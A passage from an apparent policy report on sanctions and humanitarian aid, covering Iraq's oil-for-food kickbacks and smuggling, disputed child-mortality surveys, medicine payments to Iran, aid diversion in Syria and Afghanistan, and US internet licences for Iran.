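6. The government distributed the goods in the centre and south, including a monthly food ration. UN agencies did so in the three Kurdish provinces of the north.

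Of every $100 of oil revenue, $53 was for goods for Iraq's centre and south, $13 was for goods for the north, and $30 was for compensation to victims of the invasion of Kuwait. Most of the rest paid for UN staff and weapons inspections. In 2000 the Security Council raised the share for the centre and south to $59 and cut the share for compensation to $25.

At first Iraq could sell only $2 billion of oil every six months. The UN Security Council raised the limit in 1998 and abolished it in December 1999. The list of permitted imports also grew, from food and medicine to 24 categories that included electricity, housing and spare parts for the oil industry.

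### Iraq's choice of buyers and suppliers

The government in Baghdad could choose who bought its oil and, except for some goods for the north, who supplied its imports. It had rejected the 1991 offers on grounds of sovereignty and was unlikely to accept a scheme in which foreigners picked its trading partners. The UN had little wish to pick them either. In 1991 the Secretary-General had written that it would be "highly unusual" for the UN to trade Iraqi oil itself. The United States and Britain tightened other parts of the 1996 agreement before Iraq signed it, but they did not change Iraq's right to choose its trading partners.

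Iraq used its choice of buyers to reward its friends. Traders would pay more than the official price for Iraqi oil, so permission to buy at that price was valuable. Russian companies received almost a third of the oil and French companies the next largest share, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005). Russia and France both had vetoes on the Security Council and favoured easing the sanctions. Iraq stopped selling directly to most American companies in 1998, although about 36 percent of its oil still ended up in the United States.

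Iraq also promised oil to foreign politicians, journalists and campaigners, many of whom knew nothing about the oil trade. They passed their allocations to traders for a commission. Benon Sevan, who ran the UN's Iraq office, secretly benefited from such allocations. This let the regime buy influence abroad while every official payment went into the UN's account.

### Surcharges on oil

In the autumn of 2000 Iraq also began to demand cash from buyers, payable outside the escrow account. It first asked for 10 cents a barrel, then 50. Many buyers refused, and exports stopped for the first twelve days of December. By the end of February, the programme had lost more than $2 billion in expected revenue. Iraq lowered its demand to between 25 and 30 cents, and a few traders who bought through little-known intermediaries took over much of the business.

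Iraq collected $229 million in surcharges over two years, roughly a ninth of what the programme had lost in that winter. Some of the lost revenue was only delayed, because the unsold oil was still in the ground, but this also delayed payments for food and medicine.

The sanctions committee's own oil experts had told it about the surcharges, but it decided by consensus, so one member could block any remedy, and Russia said there was not enough evidence. In October 2001 the United States and Britain got around this by withholding approval of the price until after the oil had been loaded. This let them set it close to the market price, to leave buyers too little margin to pay the surcharges.

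This worked, and Iraq gave up the surcharges in the autumn of 2002. But buyers disliked loading oil without knowing the price, and partly for this reason, sales under the programme fell from 620 million barrels in 2001 to 462 million in 2002. The lower sales left less money for civilian goods.

### How a shipload of wheat hid a kickback

Iraq earned much more from the companies that sold it goods. From mid-1999 it made suppliers who used the port of Umm Qasr pay for "inland transportation", often at far more than the real cost. In August 2000 the vice-president told all ministries to also collect an "after-sales-service" fee, which soon became a standard 10 percent. Even food suppliers had to pay it. The ministries raised contract prices to cover the fee, so suppliers lost nothing by agreeing.

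The Independent Inquiry Committee used an Iraqi record from June 2002 to trace the fees on one 41,759-ton shipload of wheat from the Australian exporter AWB.

| Payment | Dollars per ton |
|---|---|
| The UN's account paid AWB | 251 |
| AWB paid Alia, a Jordanian front company for Iraq, for "inland transportation" | 54 |
| AWB kept | 197 |
| Of the $54, Iraq's finance ministry received | 36 |
| Of the $54, Iraqi trucking, port and other bodies received | 18 |

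Some of the $54 covered the real cost of unloading the wheat and trucking it across Iraq. The finance ministry provided no service but received about $1.5 million from this one ship. Without the ministry's charge of $36 a ton, the same UN money could have bought about 17 percent more wheat.

An inspector at the port would have found the right amount of wheat. The only clue was the price, which was ambiguous because it covered delivery inside Iraq as well as the grain. In 2001 and 2002, UN staff sent the sanctions committee at least 70 reports of suspicious prices, but its members appear to have held up only one of the reported contracts over its price.

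The committee's totals for the whole programme were as follows.

| | Amount | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Oil sales | $64.2 billion | 248 |
| Goods bought by the Iraqi government | $34.5 billion | 3,614 |
| Surcharges on oil | $229 million | 139 |
| Kickbacks on goods | about $1.55 billion | 2,253 |

The last two figures are for companies whose contracts involved an illicit payment. Some of these companies may not have known about the payment, because an agent or a later buyer could have made it.

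The regime diverted goods as well as money. Civilian ministries ordered items for the defence ministry, the intelligence service and the arms industry, none of which could buy through the programme. Many of these orders were for trucks, mostly placed by the agriculture ministry, which could easily justify them as farm supplies.

### The larger income from smuggling

Surcharges and kickbacks brought in about $1.8 billion. The Independent Inquiry Committee estimated that Iraq earned $8.4 billion during the same years by selling oil outside the programme.

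| Sales outside the programme, 1997 to 2003 | Iraq's income |
|---|---|
| Jordan | $3.4 billion |
| Syria | $3.1 billion |
| Turkey | $0.8 billion |
| Egypt and other border trade | $1.1 billion |

A CIA investigation in 2004 had reached similar totals of $1.7 billion and $10.9 billion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

The trade with the neighbours was widely known. Jordan told the sanctions committee that it was importing Iraqi oil, and the committee "took note". The United States tolerated the trade with its allies Jordan and Turkey but objected to the trade with Syria, while Russia and France were reluctant to act against Syria. After Syria joined the Security Council in 2002, it could block any inquiry into its pipeline. The UN's border inspectors had orders to check only programme goods, so trucks carrying smuggled oil could drive past them.

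Oil-for-food may have helped such sales grow, but it did not start them, since Iraq had earned $2.6 billion from them before the programme began. From 1998 the UN's account paid for spare parts for oilfields and pipelines, and Iraq did not have to sell all the extra oil through the UN. The amount available for smuggling rose from 26 million barrels in 1995 to about 150 million in both 2001 and 2002. Much of the later increase went through the Syrian pipeline, which Iraq and Syria had reopened in November 2000. Iraq might have found oil for that pipeline even without the spare parts.

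### What Iraqis gained in food and health

According to the FAO, the government's rations had prevented a famine after 1991, but they shrank over the following years and child malnutrition rose. When the programme's first food arrived in March 1997, the ration provided about 1,200 kilocalories a day. By 2002 it provided about 2,200, and malnutrition among young children in the centre and south had halved since 1996, according to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme. GAO's *United Nations* reports a similar increase in food intake, from 1,300 to 2,300 calories by 2001.

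Poor families often sold part of their ration to pay for other things, and some items arrived late or in short supply. Chatham House's *Iraq* (1998) reported that Iraqis in streets and markets were complaining about "dark flour, light tea".

The gain in health is harder to measure. Human Rights Watch (2000) noted that wartime air attacks had crippled most of the electricity system, which also affected water and sewage. More food could not make up for dirty water, and the programme began to pay for large repairs only in 1998. A study for Volcker's committee concluded that the programme had maintained minimal standards of nutrition and health.

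The regime probably also saved money, since the UN's account now paid for the 1,200 kilocalories a day that the government had been providing from its own resources. The $1.8 billion in surcharges and kickbacks does not include any such saving, because the saving broke no rule.

### The comparison with the north

Saddam Hussein had withdrawn his army from the three Kurdish provinces in the north after the 1991 uprising, and UN agencies ran the programme there. Comparing the north with the rest of Iraq might show how much of the hardship was the government's fault. Malnutrition among young children in the north fell from 25.8 percent in December 1994 to 15.1 percent in April 1998, a better record than the government's, according to UN data summarised by CASI, a British campaign against the sanctions. However, the UN agencies were worse than the government at delivering the monthly food on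 time.

The comparison is a poor test of who distributed the goods better. The northern figures start more than two years before the programme's first food arrived, so some of the improvement probably came earlier. Iraq's government also bought much of what the UN agencies handed out. It spent about $2.5 billion on bulk goods and spare parts for the north, while the agencies spent $2.2 billion.

The two regions differed in other ways. The north had 15 to 20 percent of the people and was due about a fifth of the money for civilian goods, so its share per person was at least as large. UN agencies there could pay local workers and contractors in cash, which the programme did not allow in the centre and south. The Kurdish authorities also earned money from the oil trucks on their way to Turkey. But rival Kurdish parties fought a civil war in the mid-1990s, which must have made relief work harder.

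### The dispute over child deaths

A UNICEF survey seemed to show a far greater contrast. In 1999 interviewers asked women in 24,000 households in the centre and south, and 14,000 in the north, about every child they had borne. The results for the centre and south implied that deaths before age five had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. In the north the rate had fallen back by 1993. UNICEF's director said 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if the progress of the 1980s had continued.

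The figure of half a million dead children became the best-known statistic about the sanctions, and it helped turn governments towards narrower sanctions on named people and companies. Supporters of the 2003 invasion also used the survey. In 2010 Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, told an inquiry that child mortality had been 130 per 1,000 under Saddam Hussein and had since fallen to 40.

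Three large surveys after the invasion, in 2004, 2006 and 2011, contradicted the earlier results. They put child mortality in the late 1990s at about 40 per 1,000 and found only a slight rise after 1990. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Iraq's government rigged the 1999 survey to get the sanctions lifted. The government had supplied the interviewers in the centre and south, where the false increase appeared, while UNICEF directly supervised the work in the north. It could have pressured the interviewers or changed the data afterwards.

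A small survey in Baghdad in 1995, also conducted by government interviewers, had led researchers to estimate that the sanctions had killed 567,000 children. When some of the researchers returned in 1996 and 1997 with foreign supervisors, many of the mothers did not confirm the deaths recorded in their names, an early warning that such surveys could be unreliable.

The advocacy group GICJ, in *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, rejects Dyson and Cetorelli's study as an attempt to excuse the sanctions. Demographers who relied on the 1999 survey had estimated 380,000 to 480,000 excess deaths from 1991 to 1998, while the study for Volcker's committee found no more than 68,000 from 1991 to 1996, according to *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children*.

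Mothers can leave out a child who died long ago, so the later surveys may somewhat undercount deaths. The organisers of the 2004 survey suspected this and interviewed every household again, but the rates still came out low. For the 1999 figures to be right, all three later surveys would have had to miss about two thirds of the deaths. The governments in charge after 2003 also had no obvious reason to make Saddam Hussein's record look better. The evidence that the 1999 figures were wrong is therefore very strong, but there is weaker evidence of how the government falsified them, since Dyson and Cetorelli infer the method from the results.

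The sanctions could still have done considerable harm even if the death toll was smaller. Real earnings fell by about 90 percent in the first year, according to CESR's *Sanctions Against Iraq*. Child mortality also fell much more slowly in Iraq than in neighbouring countries, although the slower decline began in the early 1980s, before the sanctions. *Effects of international sanctions on age specific mortality* finds that sanctions substantially harm health across many countries.

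The correction also makes it harder to say how many lives oil-for-food saved, because there was probably no large surge in child deaths for it to end. Dyson and Cetorelli think rationing probably helped keep mortality down.

### Whether the ration tightened the regime's hold

About 60 percent of Iraqis depended totally on the monthly ration, according to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme. Their wages had lost most of their value, and the government distributed their food. Critics of the programme argued that this dependence on the government made people less willing to oppose Saddam Hussein. The claim is plausible, because losing a ration card would have been a disaster for a poor family.

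People's dependence on the ration is much better documented than any effect on their loyalty. Every resident was entitled to the same basket, unlike in North Korea, and UN observers checked whether distribution was fair. The observers could not have seen every quiet threat, but a universal ration gives officials less room for favouritism than one that varies by rank.

The timing also counts against the stronger version of the claim. The government set up the rationing system in 1990 and crushed the uprising in the south in 1991, years before the programme's first food arrived. In 1996 CESR's *Unsanctioned Suffering* concluded that six years of sanctions had not loosened Saddam Hussein's control. Oil-for-food therefore took over a system that already made people dependent on the state, and it reduced their hunger without making them less dependent.

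The financial controls helped keep the Iraqi state the main channel for food. To deny the regime cash, the UN paid foreign suppliers for goods that ministries had ordered, using an account that Iraqi shopkeepers and farmers could not draw on. Giving families money to spend in private shops would have reduced the state's role, but it would also have put foreign currency into an economy that the regime could tax.

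Iraqis still needed the ration after the regime fell. In September 2003, two UN agencies estimated that about 80 percent of Iraqis would become vulnerable to food shortages if the ration stopped, according to MERIP's *Iraqi Food Security in Hands of Occupying Powers* (2003).

### What the controls achieved

The surcharges and kickbacks came to less than 3 percent of the value of the oil sold. The trade ministry, which bought the food, made just over half of the government's purchases, and the ministries of oil, electricity and health made another quarter. Even allowing for the diverted trucks, most of the money was spent on civilian goods.

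The Independent Inquiry Committee also credits the programme with helping to keep weapons of mass destruction out of Iraq's hands, mainly by prolonging the sanctions. Support for the sanctions had been eroding in 1995, and they were easier to defend once Iraqis were getting more food. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles. Much of that was due to earlier UN inspections and the wider sanctions, and the programme's share cannot be separated out.

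The UN could see every order that Iraq placed through the oil-for-food programme. The sellers of Iraq's biological supplies in the 1980s had no such overview. The sanctions committee reviewed all contracts for dual-use goods, but slow approvals also delayed civilian supplies.

These controls did not cover the $8.4 billion that Iraq earned from sales outside the programme. Iraq received part of this in goods, but the regime could spend the cash on anything, including weapons if it could find a seller. Some of the governments that enforced the strictest checks on Iraq's civilian imports had allowed these sales.

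## Humanitarian exemptions: lawful aid, blocked payments and captured money

Under the oil-for-food programme, Iraq needed outside approval for its import contracts, but many later humanitarian exemptions let aid agencies and traders act without prior approval. Even so, overcompliance stops many lawful payments, and hostile governments have taken some of the money that arrives.

### How sanctions law permits aid

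Case-by-case permission is the slowest method. An aid agency or company describes the goods, the recipient and the route, and officials approve or refuse each shipment. This lets officials stop suspicious items, but applicants may wait months, and small charities may not be able to afford the lawyers.

Under a US general licence, by contrast, a company can sell most medicines to Iran without asking OFAC if it meets the licence's conditions. The company must judge for itself whether it has met them, and it pays the penalty if it is wrong.

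The UN Security Council added a standing humanitarian exemption to its own sanctions on 9 December 2022 with Resolution 2664. The vote was 14 to none, with India abstaining (UN, 2022). India said that terrorist groups had posed as charities to exploit such exemptions.

The resolution concerns asset freezes, which forbid anyone from providing money or other resources to a listed person or organisation. Before 2022, a charity that paid a fee to a ministry run by a listed minister risked violating a freeze. Now it may pay if the payment is necessary to deliver aid on time or to support basic human needs. The charity must still make reasonable efforts to limit what listed people gain.

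Lawfare's *The U.N. Security Council Adopts a Standing Humanitarian “Carve-Out”* explains that the Security Council's humanitarian exemption binds all 193 UN members. Afghanistan already had a similar one. The new exemption also applies to any future UN asset freeze unless the council decides otherwise, according to HLS PILAC (2023), a Harvard Law School programme.

The exemption has large gaps. It covers only asset freezes and certain categories of provider (International Peace Institute, 2024). These include UN agencies, the Red Cross, charities that take part in UN response plans, and their partners. A company selling medicine to a hospital on ordinary commercial terms may not qualify. Bans on particular goods remain, so charities still need permission to send medical equipment to North Korea. The resolution also does not change the sanctions that governments impose on their own, although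 OFAC added similar general licences to many of its programmes later that month.

The exemption from the sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaida was due to expire after two years. Russia wanted to extend it for only two more and asked for stronger language on aid diversion, according to Security Council Report (2024). The council instead extended it indefinitely and added a reference to terrorists' abuse of non-profit organisations. Global Observatory's *An Indefinite Humanitarian Carve-out for the ISIL/al-Qaida UN Sanctions Regime* (2024) reports that the council adopted this text, Resolution 2761, unanimously. As of late 2026, the exemption has no expiry date, and any permanent member of the council could veto an attempt to remove it.

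### A lawful order of medicine for Iran

Suppose a hospital in Tehran orders €1 million of a cancer drug from a European manufacturer. The sale is legal under American, European and UN rules, but it requires several organisations to cooperate, and most of them are free to refuse.

1. The hospital's importer asks Iran's central bank for euros. The bank may have few to spare, because sanctions have reduced Iran's oil sales and frozen much of its money abroad.
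2. The manufacturer checks the importer, the hospital and their owners against sanctions lists. This can be hard, since state bodies and foundations own much of Iran's drug industry. Iran is a small market for most manufacturers, and some prefer to stop selling there.
3. The manufacturer's bank has to accept a payment from an Iranian bank. The United States has sanctioned many Iranian banks, and several have lost access to SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions.
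4. An insurer has to cover the cargo and be confident that it could pay a claim.
5. A shipping company or airline has to carry it. Several of the largest container lines stopped serving Iran in 2018.

Overcompliance can stop the order at any step after the first, but the bank is often the hardest to persuade. If it charges 0.5 percent, it earns €5,000 on this order, and checking everyone involved may cost more than that. The penalty for a mistake could also be enormous. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling forbidden payments for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. BNP had deliberately hidden those payments, so its case was very different from an honest sale of medicine, but a bank can avoid any risk of a penalty by refusing all Iranian business.

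Even if each company involved refuses only a minority of lawful orders, most orders can end up blocked. In a hypothetical example, if the manufacturer, bank, insurer and shipper each accept 80 percent of lawful orders and decide independently, about 41 percent of orders get through.

### Shortages and their causes

Iran makes more than 90 percent of its medicines by volume, though often from imported ingredients, so sanctions tend to affect specialised treatments most. A 2016 review by Sogol Setayesh and Tim Mackey identified 73 medicines in short supply, 32 of them on the WHO's list of essential medicines. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that Iranian children with epidermolysis bullosa, a rare disease in which the skin blisters at a touch, had lost their supply of special dressings. The European manufacturer had stopped doing business with Iran, even though the dressings were exempt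 from sanctions.

Iran's government has also contributed to the shortages. In 2012 the health minister, Marzieh Vahid-Dastjerdi, complained that her ministry had received only about a quarter of the foreign currency it needed for medicine, while importers were getting subsidised dollars for luxury cars. The president dismissed her that December. Sanctions had made dollars scarce, but Iranian officials decided who got them. It is therefore hard to say how much of any shortage is due to overcompliance, and ending overcompliance entirely would not have given the ministry more dollars.

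### The Swiss and European payment channels

Switzerland tried to reassure the banks through its Swiss Humanitarian Trade Arrangement. Exporters and banks give the Swiss authorities detailed information about their Iranian partners and transactions. In return, the US Treasury assures the banks that the payments are legal, according to the Swiss government's *Payment mechanism for humanitarian supplies to Iran to take effect*. US Treasury (2020) described the channel as voluntary and said it would protect goods from "diversion by the regime".

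A trial payment in January 2020 covered cancer and transplant drugs worth about €2.3 million. Swissinfo reported that the first regular transaction came only in July and that the Swiss authorities did not reveal its value. The American assurances dealt with the banks' fear of a fine, but Iran still needed money in an account it could use. Much of its oil income was stuck in countries such as South Korea, whose banks also hesitated over Iran's COVAX payment.

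France, Germany and Britain designed their own channel, INSTEX, to avoid moving money across the border. A European company that bought Iranian pistachios would pay a European company that had sold medicine to Iran. Inside Iran, the buyer of the medicine would pay the pistachio farmer. This required trade in each direction to be roughly equal in value, but Europe bought very little from Iran after it stopped buying oil. INSTEX opened in 2019 and completed a single transaction, in March 2020, for medical goods worth about €500,000. Its shareholders, by then ten European governments, closed it in 2023 and blamed Iran for blocking further deals, while Iran said the Europeans had been too afraid of Washington.

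A larger attempt failed for political reasons. As part of a prisoner exchange in September 2023, the United States let $6 billion of Iranian money move from South Korea to supervised accounts in Qatar, to pay for food, medicine and other humanitarian goods. After Hamas attacked Israel the next month, American officials said that Iran had not spent any of the money and that they would not let it spend any soon.

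### The UN sanctions restored in 2025

The UN sanctions on Iran that came back on 28 September 2025 do not ban medicine. They mainly concern nuclear and missile technology, arms, and the assets of listed people and organisations. The humanitarian exemption in Resolution 2664, as worded, appears to apply to those asset freezes. The EU restored its own sanctions a day later, including a freeze on the assets of Iran's central bank, with humanitarian exceptions. A European bank handling the imaginary hospital's order therefore has one more set of exceptions to check.

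Researchers warned in a letter to *The Lancet* that Iran's health system could suffer as it had before the 2015 nuclear deal. Their Al Jazeera article, *Sanctions are not a humane alternative to war*, says the earlier sanctions "shattered" the health system. Their prediction will be hard to test because the United States was already enforcing much wider sanctions of its own, and the war that began in February 2026 has also disrupted hospitals, trade and the currency.

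### Syria's exchange rate

Under Bashar al-Assad, the Syrian government profited from aid through the exchange rate. Agencies working from Damascus needed Syrian pounds to pay local suppliers and staff, and they had to buy the pounds at a rate set by the central bank.

In March 2021 the official rate was 1,500 pounds to the dollar, while the free market rate was 4,700. An agency that exchanged $100 received 150,000 pounds instead of 470,000, and could buy only about $32 worth of goods. The other $68 went to whoever got the dollars at the official rate.

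The private banks that handled the exchange had to sell half the dollars to the central bank. The central bank could therefore get $50 for 75,000 pounds when the market price was 235,000 pounds, a gain of about $34. The private banks sold the remaining dollars to importers at a rate the central bank also controlled. Since the government had to approve the imports, it could use access to cheap dollars to reward its friends.

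In 2021, Natasha Hall, Karam Shaar and Munqeth Othman Agha estimated the losses in *How the Assad Regime Systematically Diverts Tens of Millions in Aid*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. They went through 779 entries in the UN's procurement database and used the contractors' locations to judge which contracts the UN had probably paid in Syrian pounds. They estimated that UN agencies exchanged at least $113 million for such contracts in 2020 and lost about $60 million of it, and that the loss over 2019 and 2020 was $100 million.

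The true loss was probably larger. The estimate leaves out salaries, cash given to families and all spending by private charities, and the UN had hidden the contractors' names on $75 million of contracts. But CSIS counts the whole gap between the two rates as diversion by the government, although the central bank was entitled to only half the dollars. The loss of about half also applied only to money that agencies changed into pounds, not to money they spent on wheat abroad.

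Aid agencies had some bargaining power. The UN negotiated a better exchange rate in 2021, and by September the gap with the market rate had fallen to 32 percent. That month the Syrian government let exporters change half their earnings at the market rate, so donors might have won a similar concession by negotiating together. In Yemen, the Houthi-run central bank also used the exchange rate to take $423 million from $2 billion of Saudi aid in 2018, according to UN monitors cited in SIGAR's *A Broken Aid System* (2025). Iraq could not capture money this way under oil-for-food because the UN paid Iraq's foreign suppliers directly.

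### Deliveries without Damascus's consent

The Assad government also used aid to reward allies and punish adversaries, as Hall (2022) describes. In July 2014 the Security Council authorised UN agencies to send aid through four border crossings into areas the government did not control. The agencies had to notify the government but did not need its permission. UN monitors checked the trucks before they entered Syria.

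Northwest Syria came to depend on aid trucked in from Turkey. More than four million people lived there, many of whom had fled Assad's forces. Agencies there could spend dollars or, from 2020, Turkish lira, so they avoided the Syrian central bank's exchange rate. Assad's government also had no control over which villages received food.

They still had to deal with other armed rulers. Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, then on the UN's terrorism list, controlled much of the northwest and the Syrian side of the main crossing. It earned money from commercial traffic there and could pressure local charities.

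The arrangement also depended on Russia, Assad's ally, not using its veto. In 2020 Russia and China forced the council to reduce the four crossings to one. Medical supplies that UN agencies had been sending from Iraq to the Kurdish-held northeast then had to go through Damascus, and many clinics ran short. The last authorisation lapsed in July 2023 after another Russian veto. Assad's government then agreed to let aid through the main Turkish crossing, which kept deliveries going but gave Assad the power to stop them.

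Cross-border aid therefore reached people whom Assad would probably have left without it, and gave his government much less money. But it worked only where a neighbouring country was willing to help and the regime had lost control. It could not help the larger number of Syrians who lived under the government.

### Flying dollars to Kabul

Before the Taliban took over Afghanistan in August 2021, foreign aid financed as much as 80 percent of government spending. Donors then stopped paying the government, and the United States froze about $7 billion of the central bank's reserves. The economy shrank by at least a fifth. Governments soon created exceptions for aid, but foreign banks still would not make ordinary transfers to Afghanistan, and the country was short of banknotes.

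The UN responded by flying in dollars, according to *Cash Shipments to Afghanistan* (2024) by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), which was the American watchdog for spending there. A contractor bought the notes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and another company flew them to Kabul, where the UN deposited them in a private bank. From December 2021 to January 2024, the UN sent at least $3.8 billion, about $35 million a week.

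The UN said none of this money went to the Taliban's central bank. But the Taliban banned foreign currency, so aid agencies have to exchange their dollars for afghanis. Private banks rarely have enough afghanis for such large sums, so they get more by selling the dollars to the central bank. ProPublica reported that UN officials do not deny that the cash ends up there, but say this is unavoidable while the Taliban run the country.

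The central bank has to give afghanis in exchange for the dollars. The Taliban gained mainly a supply of hard currency that is difficult to trace, whereas the Syrian government gained mostly from the false exchange rate. SIGAR's sources also alleged that well-connected traders manipulated the exchange rate and rigged the central bank's dollar auctions, which SIGAR reported only as a possibility.

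Ordinary Afghans gained from the same dollars. SIGAR's *U.S. Currency Shipments to Afghanistan* (2024) found that the flights had steadied the afghani and reduced inflation, which matters to any family that buys imported food. SIGAR warned that ending the flights would reverse these gains, so it left Congress to decide whether the benefit to the Taliban outweighed the benefit to everyone else.

### Taliban interference and what auditors found

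Donors spent $10.72 billion on aid to Afghans between August 2021 and 2025, including $3.83 billion from the United States. American-funded organisations told SIGAR that they had paid the Taliban at least $10.9 million in taxes, fees, duties and utility bills. That is well under 1 percent of the American spending, but UN agencies did not collect figures from the charities they funded, so the real amount was probably much higher.

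For its 2025 report, SIGAR interviewed almost 90 people, most of them anonymously. They described Taliban officials who put relatives on lists of recipients, made charities hire their associates, and directed food to Pashtun areas and away from the Hazara and Tajik minorities. In a cash programme for widows, 50 of those who collected money were Taliban men. Several people also accused UN staff of demanding bribes from contractors, estimated at 5 to 50 percent of a contract.

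The interviews show that interference took many forms, but not how much aid was diverted. One organisation guessed that "maybe around 30 to 40 percent" of donors' money reached the population, but SIGAR gives no accounts to support the figure. One aid worker said that even when the Taliban chose who received aid, those people usually needed it, because 90 percent of the country was suffering. The UN mission told AP that it investigated allegations of corruption promptly and asked anyone with evidence to report it.

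The clearest case of substitution involved teachers. In early 2022 the UN children's agency, UNICEF, paid nearly 200,000 of them a supplement equal to two months' salary. The Taliban withheld the same amount from the teachers' pay and kept it in the treasury, so the teachers gained nothing. Some donors had hoped that help with education would encourage the Taliban to let older girls return to school, but the Taliban did not change their policy.

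Health spending is harder to interpret. The ministry of public health spent about 20 billion afghanis in 2019 and 2 billion in 2022, but the Taliban could not have kept up the old budget because they had much less money than the previous government, which donors had largely financed. Still, security took 47.8 percent of spending in the first nine months of the 2025 fiscal year, according to World Bank figures in Amu TV's *World Bank says Taliban spend $1.4b on security in FY2025*.

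SIGAR also cites University of Washington research, which found that a dollar of health aid given to a government lets it cut its own health spending by 43 cents to $1.14. The same researchers found no such cut when the aid went to charities, and others have questioned the result for governments. The estimate is therefore a weak guide to Afghanistan, where donors bypassed the government.

### Afghan aid after the American withdrawal

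The United States had ended most of its aid to Afghanistan by April 2025. A State Department official told Semafor that the turning point was a growing awareness that the Taliban had begun to welcome the aid. The 2026 UN appeal for $1.7 billion was 14 percent funded by the end of April (UN, 2026) and 26 percent funded by August (KabulNow, *Only 26 Percent of Afghanistan Humanitarian Response Plan Funded*, 2026).

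Interference continued. The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, counted 84 incidents that obstructed aid in Afghanistan in October 2025 (OCHA, *Afghanistan*, 2025) and 30 in September 2026 (Rahmati, *UN Reports Restrictions on Humanitarian Aid in Afghanistan*, 2026). The Taliban may have become more cooperative, but agencies with less money also run fewer projects to obstruct. Monthly counts are volatile too. There were 86 incidents in March 2026, and OCHA's *Afghanistan* (2026) linked more than half of them to military operations during fighting with Pakistan.

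In September 2026 the Taliban's spokesman said "not a single rupee" of international aid had reached the administration, according to Afghanistan International's *Taliban Denies Receiving International Humanitarian Aid* (2026). Afghan Paper's *ثبت ۳۰ مورد مداخله طالبان در روند کمک‌رسانی* (2026) reports that a deputy minister denied interference but confirmed that the government supervised aid distribution, which he said was for transparency.

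### Estimates of deaths associated with sanctions

Even a perfect exemption for medicine would not replace the income a country loses when it cannot sell its oil or borrow abroad. With less revenue, a government may spend less on clinics and clean water. Researchers have tried to measure the combined effect on deaths by comparing many countries over time.

The best-known recent attempt is *Effects of international sanctions on age specific mortality*, which Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot published in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2025. They used data on 152 countries from 1971 to 2021 to compare each country's death rates in years with and without sanctions, adjusting for worldwide trends and for factors such as income, war and democracy.

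A simple comparison could mislead because governments often impose sanctions on countries that are already in crisis. The authors tried to rule this out in several ways:

- They gave more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones.
- They checked whether deaths had begun to rise before the sanctions started, and found no significant rise.
- They tested whether past sanctions predicted deaths better than future sanctions did, which was the case.
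- They used the gap between a country's votes at the UN and those of the United States and Europe to predict sanctions. Disagreement at the UN makes sanctions more likely, but should have no effect of its own on health.

Sanctions were associated with an increase of about 9 percent in deaths among children under five, and about 2 percent among people aged 60 to 80. The effect on infants grew the longer sanctions lasted. From these results, the study estimated that unilateral sanctions (American or EU sanctions on countries not also under UN sanctions) caused 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 368,000 to 761,000.

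transnational.live's *What Mearsheimer Gets Right — and Wrong — About 38 Million Sanctions Deaths* (2026) points out that the estimate multiplies an average effect across many populations, rather than counting people who died because a particular medicine failed to arrive. The study behind the estimate attributes 3.6 percent of all deaths in the sanctioned countries to sanctions, which implies nearly 16 million deaths a year there from all causes, more than a quarter of the world's total. Iran, Cuba, Venezuela and the other countries under broad sanctions account for only a small part of those 16 million. Most of the estimated sanctions deaths must therefore come from countries under narrower measures, where it is less obvious how sanctions would kill so many people.

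Using UN votes to predict sanctions is open to doubt too. A government that opposes Washington at the UN may also run its economy badly, and its people could die younger for that reason. Most of the results held after adjustment for trade and economic policy. Poor data are harder to correct for. Many sanctioned countries do not register deaths reliably, so the figures come partly from surveys and models, and a government can badly distort a survey, as Iraq's did in 1999.

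The study found no significant effect of UN sanctions. The authors suggest that the UN may take more care to protect civilians, but say their data cannot rule out a large effect. Earlier research, by contrast, found greater losses in life expectancy under UN sanctions than under American ones. This disagreement makes it hard to trust any one figure for a particular type of sanction.

The study was funded by the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank that has long criticised American sanctions and where Weisbrot is a director. An earlier paper of his blamed the 2017 sanctions on Venezuela for more than 40,000 deaths, but researchers at Brookings rejected its method. The 2025 study uses different, stronger methods, and Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues called its evidence compelling in *Beyond national resilience* (2025).

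Based on these results, broad economic sanctions probably raise death rates, although the worldwide number of deaths is very uncertain. The study does not separate the effect of blocked medicine from that of lost income, so its results cannot be used to estimate how many of these deaths better exemptions could prevent.

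## Internet services for Iranians: licences, satellites and shutdowns

Since 2010 the United States has let American companies provide communications software to people in Iran, while barring the Iranian government from most of it. This is the closest precedent for AI services, because the software often runs on the provider's own servers and officials could use it as easily as citizens. Iranians have gained less than the rules allow, because many companies would not offer services the rules permitted and the Iranian state blocked many of the rest.

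### What the licences allowed

The rules first covered free services for personal communication over the internet, according to OFAC's *Interpretive Guidance and Statement of Licensing Policy on Internet Freedom in Iran*. General License D added paid services and hardware in May 2013, according to Mondaq's *OFAC Issues General License Authorizing the Export to Iran of Services*. OFAC replaced it with D-1 in 2014. OFAC issued the current rules, General License D-2, in September 2022, a week after 22-year-old Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police. Protests had spread across Iran after her death.

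| Year | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Companies could offer free services and software for personal communication |
| 2013 (D) | They could also charge for them, and sell devices such as phones |
| 2014 (D-1) | The permission grew to cover some foreign-made products |
| 2022 (D-2) | The word "personal" went, and the list of examples grew to include social media, video calls, online learning, maps and automated translation |
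| 2024 | OFAC moved D-2 into its permanent regulations and excluded the most powerful personal computers |

D-2 covers software that is "incident to" internet communication or "enables" it, whereas earlier licences covered only software "necessary to enable" it. The change gives exporters more confidence, according to *United States Expands Sanctions Authorization of Internet-Based Activities in Wake of Protests*, a comparison by the law firm Gibson Dunn. D-2 also covers cloud services that support communication or any other lawful transaction with Iran.

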